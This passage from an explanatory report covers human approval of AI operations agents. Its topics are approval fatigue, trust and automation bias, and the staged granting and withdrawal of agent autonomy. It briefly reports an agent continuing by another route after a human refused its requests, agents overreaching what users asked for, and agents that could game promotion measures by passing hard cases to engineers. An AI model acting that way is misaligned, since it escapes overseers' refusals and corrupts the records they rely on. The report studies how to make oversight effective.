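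Thirty seconds was enough for the displays on which people made the most mistakes, but slightly too short for the two that helped most. Organising the evidence may be better than listing it in order, but the study is too small to be sure. After adjustment, the organised display was about 8 percentage points better, with a plausible range from 20 points better to 4 points worse. The volunteers were judging office tasks, and an experienced operator might be faster.

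An approver with 200 requests in a twelve-hour shift gets one every three or four minutes. At the speeds in the table, reading them all properly would take about two hours, which seems feasible. Attention is the bigger problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in a practice environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for fewer prompts, so the exact rates may not carry over to operators. The decline still suggests that an approver on the 150th request may be less likely to refuse a dangerous one.

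Besides habit, repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep work moving rather than growing trust, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests. Some people stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action.

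An approver may also have plenty of time but no way to reconstruct the diagnosis. Prompts often show a command but not its effect, and approving a command to run a script means approving whatever the script contains. An engineer who can confirm only that the drain command is valid and names a real data centre can't tell whether draining it is the right decision. Better displays don't always solve this. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the organised display and 7 of 30 with the plain log.

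An approval is a real decision if the engineer would probably refuse a wrong proposal. For the drain, the engineer would need to see which data centre the agent will drain, which measurements point to a network fault there and how full the other data centres will become. Hossain and colleagues recommend restating the original instruction, showing the exact action, stating its combined effect and linking each claim to evidence. If the details change after the review, the system should check again.

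Engineers must also be able to refuse in practice. An engineer who has no other remedy ready, and who will be blamed for a longer outage, has a strong reason to approve the agent's request. The agent could hand over its findings so that an engineer who refuses can build on them. A refusal must also stay in effect. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent then continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still within the intended limit.

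Companies can test whether reviewers are really checking an agent's proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. It also recommends planting wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they can take effect, to see whether reviewers notice. If approvals are a formality, the agent's real level is higher than its configured one. A company with an L2 agent may then be running an L3 agent without the limits and checks it would have required before granting L3.

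### The case for not asking

If nobody ever refuses, asking for approval only delays the action, and during an outage customers have to wait longer. People who use Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. In the experiment with planted commands, an automated check blocked 89% of the commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The check stopped 800 commands that a human had approved, and humans stopped six that the check had allowed. These figures make it hard to defend keeping the human prompt in place of the automated check as a safety measure. Google also regards L2 partly as a short-lived stage for building confidence in the safety checks.

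A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people review, because most proposals may deserve approval. If the agent makes no mistakes, a reviewer who reads carefully and one who never reads will produce the same record, so planted errors are more informative. People also refuse more often when a request contains a choice they can have a view on, which a plan does and a single command often doesn't. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

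Automated review works less well when the danger isn't obvious. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People asked to approve or reject each action let through 40% of the overreaching ones, and automated review let through about 46%. A model may recognise a destructive command more reliably than a tired human does, but it is harder to tell from a command whether the user wanted it.

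Yan also had a third group decide in advance, by setting standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and let through 60% of the overreaching actions, nearly all by approving them when asked. Operators who mark most categories of incident "ask first" could make the same mistake, because the rule looks cautious but leaves the decision to whoever is on call.

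Some users watch the agent work instead of approving each action. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, experienced users of the coding agent approve more actions automatically than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Watching suits long tasks with many small steps, but it is less useful for draining a data centre, which may overload the others before anyone can react. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

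## Trust, reliance and when each is justified

Research on automation separates trust, which is what people think of a system, from reliance, which is what they let it do, because people can rely on a system without trusting it. One engineer may approve a drain after a two-second glance because they believe the agent is nearly always right. Another may approve it just as quickly because they doubt the agent but have no time to check it. The approval log looks the same for both, but better evidence about the agent would help only the engineer who has time to read it.

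### An attitude and a behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the automation's output or action stand. An operator relies on an automatic failover whenever it is switched on, whether or not they trust it.

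Trustworthiness is how capable the automation actually is of serving a person's goals. Calibration is the match between the person's trust and that capability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the behaviours that tend to follow. Misuse means relying on automation too much, so that people monitor it badly or follow it when they shouldn't. Disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their potential benefits.

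Disuse often starts with false alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley blame on designers who forget how rare the fault is. Suppose a detector checks the online shop's database 100,000 times, and the database is faulty during 100 of those checks. If the detector catches 99% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of the healthy checks, it produces 99 genuine alarms and 999 false ones. The vendor can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, but about ten in every eleven alarms are false, so an operator who has learned to doubt them is usually right.

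Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without considering how people will perform afterwards. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the software doesn't do. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so retraining the operator may not correct either.

### Trust in the case at hand

An operator's trust in an agent can match the agent's average accuracy but still be too high or too low for particular tasks. Suppose an agent correctly diagnoses 95% of full disks and 55% of database faults, and the two are equally common. An operator who expects it to be right 75% of the time, which is its average, will check too many disk diagnoses and too few database ones.

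Lee and See have terms for what this operator lacks. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Functional specificity means having a separate level of trust for each function, such as diagnosing disks or diagnosing databases. Temporal specificity means that trust changes when the capability does, for example after a release alters the log format the agent reads.

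The autonomy people give an agent may depend more on the person than on the task. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% may partly reflect individual developers giving agents more autonomy in some activities than in others, so the result doesn't show that developers ignore the task. It does suggest that two operators on the same rota could supervise the same agent very differently.

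### When trust and reliance part

According to Lee and See, operators' beliefs about automation shape their trust in it, that trust shapes their intention to rely on it, and they act on that intention if circumstances permit. An operator may trust a tool, for example, but not use it because setting it up would take longer than doing the job by hand. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect reliance.

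Conversely, time pressure can justify relying on an agent the engineer doubts. Suppose an outage costs the shop 10 units a minute, and an agent proposes a drain. The engineer thinks the agent is wrong one time in ten and would need five minutes to check. If a wrong drain would cost 400 units, checking costs 50 units in delay and saves an expected 40 at most, so the engineer should let the drain go ahead. If a wrong drain would cost 2,000 units, the expected loss is 200 and the check is worth making. The engineer's trust in the agent, expressed as the estimated chance of error, is the same in both cases, but whether reliance is justified also depends on the harm an error would do, the cost of waiting and the chance that a check would catch the error.

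Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured participants' trust in an automatic aid separately from their behaviour. The 80 participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, saw the aid's answer, and could then change their own. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50%, the level expected by chance, to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the others.

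Reported trust, which participants rated every ten images, didn't change reliably in either group. But people whose aid was improving tended to adopt its answer more often when it disagreed with theirs, and people whose aid was getting worse did so less often. The effect was small, and only the difference between the two trends was statistically reliable. A company that only asks operators how much they trust an agent could miss a change in how they use it.

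Worry doesn't necessarily make people careful either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers were very or extremely concerned about agents having excessive permissions, and the same percentage said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Approving actions this way was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), even after adjustment for how much and how long they had used agents.

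Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully didn't reliably review its actions carefully too. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved actions without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Fatigue may be part of the reason, since about 63% of respondents found at least half of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, but the answers are self-reported and can't establish a cause. For operators, the equivalent risk is reading an agent's diagnosis closely and then approving the command that follows without checking it closely.

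### How failures change trust

*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* summarises three patterns often described in research on how trust develops. Trust at one moment depends strongly on trust the moment before. Failures lower trust more than successes raise it. Trust also stabilises as people get used to a system.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tested this with 40 drivers who had little or no experience of automated driving. Each made three simulated motorway trips of about 15 minutes and could watch videos while the car drove. On the third trip, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Drivers rated their trust in the system eight times per trip, on a scale from 1 to 7.

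Ebinger and colleagues found that trust fell immediately after a failure, then recovered fully over time. Whether the failure came early or late made no reliable difference to the size of the drop. Earlier experiments had disagreed about timing, and Ebinger and colleagues suspect this was because they measured trust differently. One found late failures more damaging, but it measured trust only at the end, when a late failure was still recent. Another found early failures more damaging, but it added up ratings over the whole session, so it captured less of the aftermath of a late failure.

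The drivers watched the road more as soon as the swerving began and less as soon as it stopped, but their trust took longer to recover. An operator might likewise stop watching an agent before their trust in it has returned.

Malik describes a harsher pattern at Azure, where one visible failure can destroy trust built over months. The two accounts are compatible because a swerve in a simulator hurts nobody and the driver has to carry on, whereas a company that has suffered an outage can withdraw the agent, and then nobody sees it succeed again. Ebinger and colleagues' experiment suggests that trust can recover if people keep seeing reliable performance, but it doesn't show how long that would take after real harm.

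The severity of earlier failures also affects trust. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of people working with a robot, found that trust fell more sharply when a severe failure followed a mild one than when it followed another severe one, apparently because the mild failure had led people to expect that later ones would be mild too. An operator who has seen an agent make only harmless mistakes may react the same way the first time it causes an outage.

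Trust does not always follow the usual curve. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell after a block of trials without errors and rose after a block with failures.

A fall in trust doesn't always make trust better calibrated. An operator who knows that an agent is wrong 6% of the time should expect about one error in every 17 incidents, so another ordinary mistake is no reason to trust it less. The operator does have good reason to trust it less if it makes a kind of mistake that nobody thought possible.

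Practice alone may not teach people to tell these apart. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in the UK judge 15 predictions from an AI that classifies skin lesions. Their trust came no closer to the AI's actual performance as they worked through the cases. Some participants had first learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the prediction. This warning improved calibration on individual cases, but not in ratings of the system as a whole.

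Participants got no feedback on which predictions were correct, so they had little to learn from. Operators usually find out whether a service recovered, which is more helpful but can still mislead them. If an agent restarts a payment service that is slowly filling its memory, response times improve for a while even if the agent's diagnosis is wrong.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information, even when that information is correct. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it.

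In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so, an error of commission. The same pilots insisted in an interview that they would only have reduced its power to idle. Experienced air-traffic controllers made errors of omission in a 2005 simulation, where they used a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the device failed near the end, far fewer of them noticed a conflict than when they worked without it.

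Both errors could happen in one night at the shop. An agent reports a network fault and the engineer approves a drain, although a graph on the same screen shows that errors began with a new release. The engineer also misses a second fault because the agent hasn't reported it.

Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the dangerous command planted among their prompts. This looks like an error of commission, in which someone follows the machine despite contrary information, since the prompt displayed the command. But it may partly be inattention, because testers who never read the command had no contrary information to ignore. Clearer evidence may help people who read it and still defer to the machine, but people who have stopped reading probably need fewer approval requests.

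Not reading can also be reasonable. If an agent's routine restarts are almost always right and easy to reverse, checking each one takes time that the engineer could spend on riskier actions. Reliance becomes misuse when the engineer also stops checking actions that should be checked. Wu and colleagues found some evidence of this. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they weren't more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

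Experience doesn't reliably eliminate automation bias, even in experts. Relying on automation for years can also erode the skill needed to notice its mistakes.

### What experienced users of a coding agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how reliance develops in everyday work with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asked for approval before each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

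More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The data fit that explanation, but they measure reliance, not trust or calibration. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, or may simply have changed the default settings to suit their preferences. Users disappointed by the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Above all, the figures don't show whether users interrupted the right turns. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction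 (32% of interruptions), but 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much.

From August to December 2025, Claude's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Reliance grew along with performance, as good calibration would require. But this evidence is limited, because Claude judged which tasks had succeeded and the employees work for the company that makes it.

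Anthropic warns that the shift from approving to monitoring may be slower outside software development, in fields where results are harder to test before release. Operators, for example, often see the effect of an agent's action only when customers do, while a developer can run an agent's code before anyone uses it.

These habits have been harder to interpret as trust since August 2026, when Anthropic made an automated check of each action the default for most subscribers. Users no longer have to decide to let the agent run. Relying on that check may be better justified than relying on one's own attention. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, flagged sessions aren't typical, and users had chosen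 their own mode, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the users who chose each one.

### Why 94% accuracy did not win approval

Managers deciding whether to let an agent act alone face the same problem on behalf of a whole organisation. When Azure's network agents could only advise, their recommendations were 94% accurate, but that wasn't enough for the organisation to let them act. Malik says it agreed after extensive demonstrations, small extensions of authority and detailed safety analysis. Malik ranks this "trust deficit" as the hardest barrier to autonomous operations.

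Malik blames three attitudes. Organisations treat human errors as chances to learn but AI errors as failures of the system. Decision-makers can't question an AI about its reasoning as they would a colleague. They also focus on the worst thing the AI could do when they should consider its expected value.

The last complaint is easy to test with invented numbers. Suppose an agent and a team of engineers each handle 1,000 similar incidents. An error that causes a major outage does 500 units of damage, and any other error does 1. The agent makes 60 errors, including one that causes an outage. The engineers make 100 errors, with an expected 0.1 outages, or one in every 10,000 incidents.

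| Who handles 1,000 incidents | Accuracy | Minor errors | Outages | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 90% | 99.9 | 0.1 | about 150 |
| Agent that causes an outage | 94% | 59 | 1 | 559 |
| Agent with the engineers' outage risk | 94% | 59.9 | 0.1 | about 110 |
| Less accurate agent that cannot cause an outage | 88% | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The more accurate agent costs nearly four times as much as the engineers, and a single outage accounts for 500 of its 559 units. Managers who asked about the worst case would be asking about the largest part of the expected cost. Accuracy can't determine which to rely on, because it counts every error equally.

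The same arithmetic can favour the agent. If its outage risk is no higher than the engineers', its total is about 110 units, compared with 150 for the engineers. Managers who then reject it because it could cause an outage are making the mistake Malik describes, since the engineers could cause one too. Even an agent that is less accurate than the engineers is the better choice if it makes only minor mistakes, perhaps because its permissions rule out anything that could cause an outage.

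With 60 errors per 1,000 incidents, the agent breaks even with the engineers at about 0.18 expected outages, or one in roughly 5,500 incidents. A trial of 1,000 incidents is too short to show whether an agent is above or below that rate. An agent that averages one outage per 1,000 incidents has about a 37% chance of completing the trial without any, while an agent as safe as the engineers has about a 10% chance of causing at least one and looking dangerous. Malik reports the 94% but not how harmful the other 6% would have been, so we can't tell from the figure whether Azure's managers were too cautious.

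The complaint about uneven standards is also only partly fair. Because automation repeats its mistakes, it makes sense to investigate an agent's error as a fault in a system. But that doesn't justify excusing an equally serious human error, or ignoring a bad runbook that every engineer follows.

People also don't always judge machines more harshly than humans. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants evaluated experts who worked with AI support. When the expert failed, trust in the expert fell, but trust in the AI didn't measurably change. The study didn't test whether the two effects differed, and judging an expert isn't the same as approving an autonomous system. Still, people may blame whoever seems to be in charge. If so, an engineer who approves an agent's bad recommendation could take most of the blame, and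 the agent would take it only when it acted alone.

Lee and See's three grounds for trust in automation help explain the worry about hidden reasoning. The grounds are the automation's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers intended. Trust that rests on only one of them tends to be fragile. Malik's 94% is evidence of performance alone, and it covers only the incidents that occurred. Knowing how the agent reaches a decision would help managers predict what it will do in other incidents, though the agent's own explanation may not be reliable.

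### Whether trust is the right target

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied the idea of calibrated trust too broadly. Calibration compares trust with trustworthiness, so someone must be able to tell whether the AI's output was correct. It also assumes that the goals and options stay fixed while the person decides. These conditions hold in what decision theorists call small worlds, where people can list the possible states and outcomes, but not in large worlds, where some of these are unknown or unknowable.

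Benk and Sokol describe a hiker in fog who asks an AI which of two paths to take. The AI correctly recommends the shorter one. That path has no trees, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and suffers a head injury. The AI was trustworthy about distance, but distance was the wrong basis for the choice, and waiting or turning back might have been better than either path.

Operators face the same problem. An online shop's agent might correctly find that draining a data centre will end the errors fastest, but the drain would also empty the baskets of customers who are about to pay. The shop might have preferred ten more minutes of slow pages. The engineer couldn't have predicted this from the agent's record of accurate diagnoses, because nobody had told the agent, or perhaps even decided, which loss mattered more.

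This is a good objection to using one trust score for everything an agent does, but much of operations is a small world. When a temporary directory fills up or a database master fails, engineers know the acceptable remedies and can check the result within minutes. Companies tend to grant autonomy for familiar faults like these, so calibration is most useful where agents most often act alone. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems and don't claim that trust is irrelevant.

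Deciding whether to let the agent act is harder in an unfamiliar incident, because its past accuracy is little guide to how it will perform. Benk and Sokol point out that, besides delegating, people can handle uncertainty by following rules set in advance or proceeding in small steps. An operator could let the agent move 5% of the traffic, look at the effect and then decide about the rest. That requires much less trust than a full drain because a mistake would affect fewer customers and be easier to undo. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

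Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot to automate trust calibration. It estimated scores for the user's trust and its own trustworthiness, and intervened when the gap between them grew too large. They tried it in 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law. The trustworthiness score started from the model's results on a general benchmark, which had little to do with the task, and the system didn't intervene more readily when the stakes were higher. They concluded that such a system should use the evidence directly rather than the difference between two scores. An engineer deciding on a drain could likewise look at how the agent's earlier drains turned out under similar load and what happened when one went wrong.

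## How authority is extended step by step

The best evidence for whether an agent should be allowed to act is how its earlier actions turned out. A new agent has no such record, so companies extend its authority in steps. The agent works first on past incidents, then on live ones where only humans can act. Next it suggests actions, then acts with approval, then acts alone on a few kinds of incident, and later on more. Promotion means raising an agent's authority for a given kind of incident, and demotion means lowering it.

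Zhao and colleagues add the rule that claims about a system should not go beyond what was shown in the most demanding step it has been through. Good results on old incidents therefore don't justify claims about how it handles live ones.

### What each step can show

Suppose the online shop's web servers hang about 40 times a week, and the usual fix is to restart the hung server.

Replay is the easiest way to test an agent for this job. The agent receives the logs and measurements from past incidents, and engineers compare its answers with the fixes that worked. It can work through hundreds of cases in a day without affecting customers. However, the records reflect hindsight, because engineers mostly saved the data that turned out to matter. The agent also can't ask for a measurement that nobody took. Zhao and colleagues add that production records overrepresent incidents that somebody detected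 and documented.

The result of a replay also depends on how it is scored. On OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark of 500 recorded failures, accuracy was 76.0% for naming the faulty service but 20.7% for finding all the root causes. Google counts a mitigation as correct only if it exactly matches the verified one, including the program and version to roll back. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe nightly tests of this kind on recent incidents, which help determine whether a new version of an agent can be released. Some teams also test the agent's tools in a sandbox, a copy of the system where it can actually restart servers, although faults that engineers inject may be cleaner than natural ones.

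In shadow mode, the agent works on live incidents but only humans can act. Nobody knows the answer yet, so there is no hindsight. If the engineers can't see the agent's conclusions, they decide independently, so agreement between them and the agent is informative. But shadow mode can't show whether the agent's choice would have worked. If the agent chose to restart server 12 and the engineer restarted server 14, the team learns only what happened to server 14. The team also can't test the agent's second attempt, because by then the engineer has changed the situation.

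When engineers start to see the agent's suggestions, a company can find out whether the suggestions help. Google has enough incidents to run controlled comparisons, and its engineers mitigated incidents 10% faster when they were given a suggested cause. But once engineers see the suggestions, the company can no longer compare the agent's conclusions with ones engineers reached independently, because automation bias can make engineers agree with the agent more often even if it hasn't improved.

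Action with approval tests the steps between a decision and its effect, including permissions, commands, the check that the server has recovered and the rollback if it hasn't. Zhao and colleagues want a contract for every such action, covering its preconditions, preview, approval, expected result and rollback.

The results of this step reflect the decisions of both the agent and the approver. If engineers reject 5 of 100 proposed restarts and the other 95 succeed, the executed restarts have a perfect record, but the agent alone might have got five wrong. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns against leaving rejected and timed-out proposals out of the count. Approval rates can also hide corrections. In one of Jarmak's examples, a reviewer approves every database query, but only after correcting its time window or target. The approval rate is 100%, yet an agent acting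 alone would keep making the same error.

Engineers can learn how an agent performs on its own only by letting it act without approval. Zhao and colleagues recommend a canary, a small trial on the live system limited to narrow, reversible actions. The trial should compare recovery and side effects with those of incidents handled another way, because some servers recover without intervention and their recovery would otherwise be attributed to a restart. Such evidence is rare, and neither of the two systems in their audit that could make changes had been tested in a controlled comparison in production.

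Expanding an agent's authority means letting it handle more kinds of fault, more servers or busier hours. Earlier success is weak evidence that it can do so safely. As Jarmak points out, hundreds of clean restarts don't show that the same agent can safely rotate credentials, which means replacing the passwords and keys that programs use to reach one another. A botched rotation could lock operators out of the systems they need for the repair. The agent can use its existing tools and limits for the new kind of task, but it needs a separate track record on that task.

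### Why frequent, reversible faults come first

Malik advises companies to "start with the boring problems", the frequent and simple ones. These problems provide plenty of data, and mistakes on them do little harm while people are still deciding whether to trust the agent. Improvement is easy to see, and engineers can correct the agent and soon find out whether the correction worked. According to Malik, companies that begin with rare, complex incidents tend to get impressive demonstrations that are of limited use in production.

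Zhao and colleagues want the first action to be frequent, reversible and automatically testable. They cite Narya, a system that chose from a small set of mitigations and went through nine experiments in production. Automatic testing matters because a record is useful only if somebody knows how each action turned out. Software can check within a minute whether a restarted server is answering requests, but checking whether a change to the shop's database has corrupted old orders takes longer.

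Low risk and reversibility are separate requirements. Deleting old log files from a full disk is usually harmless, but nobody can undo it, and the files may turn out to be the only evidence about another incident. Moving them to cheap storage would free disk space and let engineers restore them later.

Simple faults may be a poor place to start, because ordinary automation often handles them already. If a ten-line script reliably restarts hung servers, the agent adds cost and unpredictability. A better first category might be faults that recur every day but vary too much for a fixed rule, such as servers that hang for five or six different reasons, as long as every remedy available to the agent is reversible.

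### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent fails 1% of the time, its chance of handling *n* independent incidents without a failure is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 299 incidents. A team that has seen 299 incidents without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives the same figure for inspecting manufactured goods.

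More generally, the upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For all but small samples, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Quality Digest (2017) gives the example of 30 samples without a failure, for which the upper bound is 10%.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failures seen | Runs needed | At 40 incidents a week | At 2 a week |
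|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 5% of the time | 0 | 59 | 1.5 weeks | 7 months |
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 0 | 299 | 7.5 weeks | 2.9 years |
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 1 | 473 | 12 weeks | 4.5 years |
| Fails less than 0.1% of the time | 0 | 2,995 | 1.4 years | 29 years |

The last requirement matches a worked example in the documentation of reliability, a Python package for such calculations.

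Microsoft's *run modes*, a guide to configuring its operations agent, recommends reviewing the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then letting it act alone where engineers consistently approve. At 40 incidents a week, that gives 80 to 160 runs. If none of them fails, that is enough to put the failure rate below about 3.7% after two weeks or 1.9% after four. At two incidents a week, the same period gives only four to eight runs, and an agent that fails half the time could complete four without a failure. However, the guide generally recommends keeping review mode for production incidents, and suggests autonomy for daily health checks and incidents in test systems.

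A percentage without a count can mislead in the same way. Jarmak contrasts nine unmodified approvals out of ten with ninety out of a hundred. Both are 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100% in the first case, and from 82% to 95% in the second. A practitioner's article that Jarmak cites proposes promoting an agent at about 95% unmodified approvals but gives no measurements to support that threshold.

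The team must also choose its test before it starts. Suppose it plans for 299 clean runs, sees one failure and decides to continue to 473. An agent that fails 1% of the time then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

Requiring a clean run also excludes some good agents. An agent that fails once in 200 incidents has half the failure rate the 1% target allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 incidents without a failure. An agent that fails once in 1,000 has a 74% chance. Planning from the start for 473 incidents with one failure allowed raises the second agent's chance to 92%, but takes about another month for the web servers.

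### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that incidents are independent, and many aren't. A faulty release may hang ten servers in one evening for the same reason. If the agent gets one right, it will probably get all ten right, so the ten runs count for little more than one. If the 299 clean runs came in batches of ten, the team might have only about 30 independent observations, and the upper bound would be 10% instead of 1%. Reviewers can create dependence too. Jarmak notes that a record reviewed by one person measures the agent and that person together.

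The system also changes while the team is counting. At two incidents a week, the earliest runs would be nearly three years old when the count reached 299, and the shop might have replaced its web servers by then. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), an assessment of a language-model service covers the model, its instructions, how it retrieves information, its filters, and several other settings. A change in any of these, in the incidents, or in how the team judges success can invalidate part of the evidence.

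Rare disasters are the hardest to rule out from an agent's record. To show that an agent causes a major outage in fewer than one in 10,000 incidents, a team would need about 30,000 clean runs, or more than 14 years at 40 a week. Jarmak concludes that for some actions, no local record, however clean, can justify autonomy, and that these should always need human approval. For other actions, engineers can limit the harm by design, for example by preventing the agent from restarting more than one server in twenty at a time. The team then needs evidence that the limit holds, which it can get by deliberately testing it.

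Even a long record is useless if it counts the wrong things as successes. A restart command that finishes without an error has not succeeded if the server never becomes healthy again. Neither has a fix that fails two days later, so the team has to keep linking later failures to the original action.

An operator can grant authority for a limited period instead of setting one fixed target. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a company deploys self-driving vehicles in stages. At each stage, the company conservatively estimates the chance that the vehicles will run without failure for a set period. The small early deployment limits the risk, and its safe operation supports a stronger prediction for the next stage. An operator could similarly check whether the evidence supports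 allowing the next 20 restarts without human approval, then check again after those restarts.

### Promotion measures

Malik's system promotes an agent on five measures. Each of them can look good for a bad reason.

| Measure | What it counts | Why a good figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Incidents resolved correctly without a human | The agent may be passing the hard ones to engineers |
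| Time to resolution | Average time from incident to verified fix | It may be handling only the quick ones |
| Unnecessary or incorrect actions | Share of actions that were not needed or were wrong | A healthy server is still healthy after a needless restart, so nobody may notice |
| Rollbacks | How often the system undoes an action automatically | The checks that trigger a rollback may be missing bad results |
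| Human overrides | How often humans reverse the agent's decision | Engineers may have stopped checking |

An agent can be promoted only after staying above a threshold on all five measures for a minimum period. This helps because many ways of improving one measure make another worse. An agent that restarts servers at the slightest sign of trouble might resolve incidents faster, but it would also take more unnecessary actions. Malik reports that Azure's agents acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, and that none of those actions visibly affected customers.

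*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work shared by people and agents, adds several measures. One is the abstention rate, or how often the agent declines to decide, which would expose an agent that avoids hard cases. Another is whether performance is stable across shifts, teams and data conditions. The protocol sets no thresholds because the right ones depend on the field. In the shop, for example, a needless restart wastes a few seconds, but a needless failover might lose orders.

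Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give a formula for promoting an agent. They divide its work on one skill into successive batches and calculate the share of outputs that a human corrected in each. For promotion, this correction rate must be below a set limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. Where the company has a reliable way to score quality, enough outputs must also pass. A human must then authorise the promotion.

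If the formula is applied strictly, an agent that needed no corrections in either batch would never be promoted, because it has not improved. Weber and Taneja acknowledge a second weakness, that corrections can fall because reviewers stop checking, and they too recommend planting errors. Their trial used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and had a language model score the written answers, so it doesn't test the promotion rule.

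Jarmak would also test the reviewers' understanding. Before a promotion, engineers would predict which resources an action will affect and work out how to undo it, and only then see the answers. If they can't do this for a restart, they are poorly prepared to set its limits or recognise when it has gone wrong.

### Demotion rules

Promoting an agent to greater autonomy is slow and needs a human signature, while demoting it should be fast and automatic. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), a design for agents that repeat routine tasks, requires no one's permission to reduce autonomy. One trigger is a lasting difference between what the agent does and what a shadow process, run for comparison, would have done, so the shadow process has to keep running on a sample of cases after promotion.

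Malik's system has a circuit breaker for each category of incident. If the agent's failure rate in a category exceeds a threshold within a set period, the system lowers the agent's authority for that category only. An agent that starts mishandling hung web servers can therefore keep replacing failed network links.

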